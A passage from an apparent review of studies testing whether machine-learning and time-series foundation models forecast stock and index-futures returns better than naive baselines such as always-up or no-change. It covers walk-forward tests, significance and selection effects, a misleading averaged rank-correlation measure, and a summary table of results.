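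Cheung then ran a walk-forward test with three two-year test periods between 2020 and 2026, on companies excluded from the model's training data. The horizons ranged from 2 to 128 trading days. At 128 days, the fine-tuned model scored 64.1% on S&P 500 companies and 63.0% on NASDAQ-100 companies, while always-up scored 65.8% and 71.0%. Zero-shot TimesFM did worse than always-up at every horizon in both groups. At short horizons, the fine-tuned model sometimes led by a few percentage points, at most 6.1, but all the uncertainty intervals included zero.

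The 128-day comparison is less precise than you might expect from the number of companies. On S&P 500 companies, McNemar's test could use only 5, 5 and 20 windows in the three test periods, because the model and always-up agreed on the rest. Cheung therefore makes no claim of significance at this horizon. The data also have survivorship bias, which raises the base rate of rises and so helps both always-up and any model that usually predicts a rise.

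### Lower errors than other models, but not than no change

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tested six foundation models on shares of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. The models forecast daily returns up to 20 trading days ahead, in ten test windows between August 2024 and February 2026. The foundation models won eight of ten comparisons against five neural networks trained separately on each share.

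Only two of ten reported tests found a gain over a forecast of zero return that was significant at the 5% level. Both had a p-value of 0.042, and neither would remain significant after a correction for ten tests. One of the two gains also looks too large. Moirai's average error on Google was 22.9% lower than that of the zero forecast. If returns were normally distributed, a reduction that large would require explaining about 40% of their variance, whereas Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin themselves cite typical figures below 1%. Explaining 1% would lower the average error by only 0.5%. Chance could have contributed, since there were only ten windows, but I would check the calculation before treating this gain as skill.

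In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) ran a stricter test on NASDAQ-100 and S&P 500 futures. Five foundation models forecast returns 5 to 120 minutes ahead, using price data in up to four formats. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the test data, which ran from January 2025 to spring 2026. None of the 160 combinations of model, data format, horizon and market had a lower average error than a forecast of no change. Hansen's test gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets.

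Upadhyay also tested for skill at direction by simulating trades on the sign of every forecast. Before costs, the profit was significantly above zero in 7 of the 160 combinations, close to the 4 expected by chance. But the intervals for average profit were wide, and in 60% of the NASDAQ combinations they included values larger than the trading cost.

Upadhyay checked how strong a pattern had to be for the test to detect it, using artificial data in which each one-minute move repeated the direction of the last with a fixed probability. When that probability was below about 60%, even a forecaster who knew the rule usually failed, so the test would have missed a small real edge. At 80%, a simple linear model trained on such data passed in all 11 runs at the five-minute horizon on the NASDAQ series. Of two foundation models, one passed in three runs and the other in none, though they did pick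 up part of the pattern.

Forecasts can correlate with returns and still earn less than holding the index. Over 349 sessions, daily forecasts from Kronos, a foundation model trained on financial data, had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next session's NASDAQ return (p = 0.015). Trading one small contract on the sign of each forecast earned $4,682 after costs, while always holding the contract earned $13,587. Costs accounted for at most about $600 of the gap, and selling short in a rising market accounted for more. In a later sample of 119 sessions, the correlation disappeared.

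### A measure that finds skill in a random walk

Kronos also did well on a misleading measure. Upadhyay calculated the rank correlation between each day's 30-minute forecasts and their outcomes, then averaged the correlations over days. Kronos scored 0.188, but a trivial rule that always predicts a return to the recent average price scored 0.348. When Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign, so that direction was unpredictable, the trivial rule still scored 0.331.

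An example with two forecasts shows why. Suppose the rule forecasts at 10:00 and 10:30, and the price happens to rise in between. The 10:00 forecast then has a high outcome. The rise also lowers the 10:30 forecast, which leaves the 10:00 forecast as the higher of the two. The higher forecast therefore goes with the better outcome on average, although nothing at 10:00 pointed to a rise. If e₁ is the move after 10:00 and e₂ the move after 10:30, the forecasts differ by an amount proportional to e₁ and the outcomes differ by e₁ − e₂. The product of these two differences is positive on average even when both moves are random.

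Calculating one correlation over all days avoids most of this effect. On that measure, Kronos scored −0.032.

### A large gain in the opening hour

In *Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models*, Dewage, De Silva and Mondal (2026) report a far larger gain. They forecast one-minute returns in the first hour of trading for ten large technology shares. TimesFM alone had the same root-mean-square error as the historical average, 0.195%. Adding a small neural network and a random forest trained on prices from before the open reduced the error to 0.154%, and the correlation between forecasts and returns reached 0.597.

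The usual formula converts that correlation to a hit rate of about 70%, which would be extraordinarily high for such heavily traded shares. The test covers about 40 days per share, and two of the ten shares are different classes of Google stock.

The root-mean-square error fell by 21%, but the average absolute error fell by only 3%. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the gain seems to come from a small number of large moves. Dewage and colleagues say that their targets use only prices from the opening hour. If the first return nevertheless started from the previous day's close, it would include the overnight gap, which is one of the model's inputs. The first check should be to score the model again without the first minute, which would show whether this overlap explains the gain.

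### Why most papers beat their own benchmark

Gui's figure, that more than 87% of papers beat their own benchmark, comes from *A systematic review of fundamental and technical analysis of stock market predictions* (Nti, Adekoya and Weyori, 2019), which covers 122 studies from 2007 to 2018. The figure is hard to reconcile with the results above, but a little selection can produce one like it even when the forecasts have no skill.

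Suppose every model is useless and has an even chance of beating its benchmark. If each researcher tries three independent versions and reports the best, 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of the papers will report a success. If each researcher instead tries only one model, and every success is published but only one failure in seven is, successes will make up about 87% of the published papers. Neither calculation shows what happened in these 122 studies, some of which may have found real patterns. Weak benchmarks and leakage could also have raised the success rate. Gui suspects that several studies with hit rates of 80% to over 90%, including Patel and colleagues', shuffled their data before splitting it.

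Economists face the same problem. Gu and colleagues cite counts of more than 300 published signals for predicting share returns, and presume that researchers tested many more but didn't report them because they failed.

Selection may also work the other way, because anyone with a profitable method has good reason to trade on it in secret, so poor results in public studies cannot prove that nobody can forecast prices. But if researchers hold back their best methods, the published ones should be less profitable than average, which makes an 87% success rate more suspicious. This kind of selection is also difficult to test, since outsiders cannot score forecasts they never see.

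### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline alone explains a good deal of the difference in results. In several studies, the same forecasts beat one baseline but not another in the same market and period. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin's foundation models beat other neural networks but rarely beat a zero forecast. Pinto's models beat buy-and-hold but not random guesses. Cheung's fine-tuned model had smaller price errors than zero-shot TimesFM, but predicted direction no better than always guessing "up".

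Results also depend on the task. A model that ranks many shares can profit from a 51% hit rate by spreading its bets across them, which a model that times one index cannot do. The difference in task may also explain why technical indicators helped little in the studies by Hsu and colleagues and by Pinto, while past price trends were the most useful signals in the study by Gu and colleagues. A share's recent return relative to other shares may help predict its future rank, even if its own chart is almost no help in predicting whether it will rise tomorrow.

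The effects of market and horizon are harder to separate. Hsu and colleagues found that market maturity mattered, and the ranking gains seem largest among small companies, where fewer traders compete and trading costs more. The near-random results come mostly from large American companies and index futures, over periods from minutes to a day. Slower signals, such as share valuations, can work over longer horizons, but forecasts over those horizons are harder to test, for the reasons given earlier.

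The table lists the main comparisons. A dash marks a detail that the abstract, summary or headline results do not give.

| Study | Market and period | Test forecasts | Baseline | Result | Costs charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 34 indices, six years | – | Econometric models | Best machine-learning methods more accurate | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, in Quantpedia | Stock market excess returns | – | Value forecasts; buy-and-hold | Random forest 61.3% on direction, 58.8% on value | Yes |
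| Gu and colleagues, ranking | Nearly 30,000 shares, data from 1957 to 2016 | Monthly | Three-factor regression | Sharpe ratio 1.35 against 0.61 | – |
| Gu and colleagues, timing | S&P 500, same data | Monthly | Buy-and-hold | Sharpe ratio 0.77 against 0.51 | – |
| Rahimikia and colleagues | American shares, daily | – | CatBoost | Chronos trained on financial data: Sharpe ratio 5.42 against 6.39 | No; all negative at 0.40% |
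| Pinto | 440 American shares, January to June 2022 | About 54,600 | Random guesses | 49.2% to 50.2% against 50.2% | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Apple, last fifth of data from 2005 to 2018 | About 700 | 50% | 47.7% to 49.2% | No trading |
| Cheung | S&P 500 companies, 2020 to 2026, 128 days ahead | A few hundred per test period | Always-up | 64.1% against 65.8% | – |
| Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin | Five American shares, August 2024 to February 2026 | Ten 20-day windows per share | Zero return | Two of ten tests significant | No trading |
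| Upadhyay, intraday | Two index futures, January 2025 to spring 2026 | Up to 12 a day at 30 minutes | No change | 0 of 160 combinations had a meaningfully lower error | Not in the error test |
| Upadhyay, daily | NASDAQ-100 futures, January 2025 to May 2026 | 349 | Always holding the contract | $4,682 against $13,587 | Yes |
| Dewage and colleagues | Ten technology shares, opening hour, about 40 days each | About 23,000 | Historical average | Root-mean-square error 0.154% against 0.195% | No trading |
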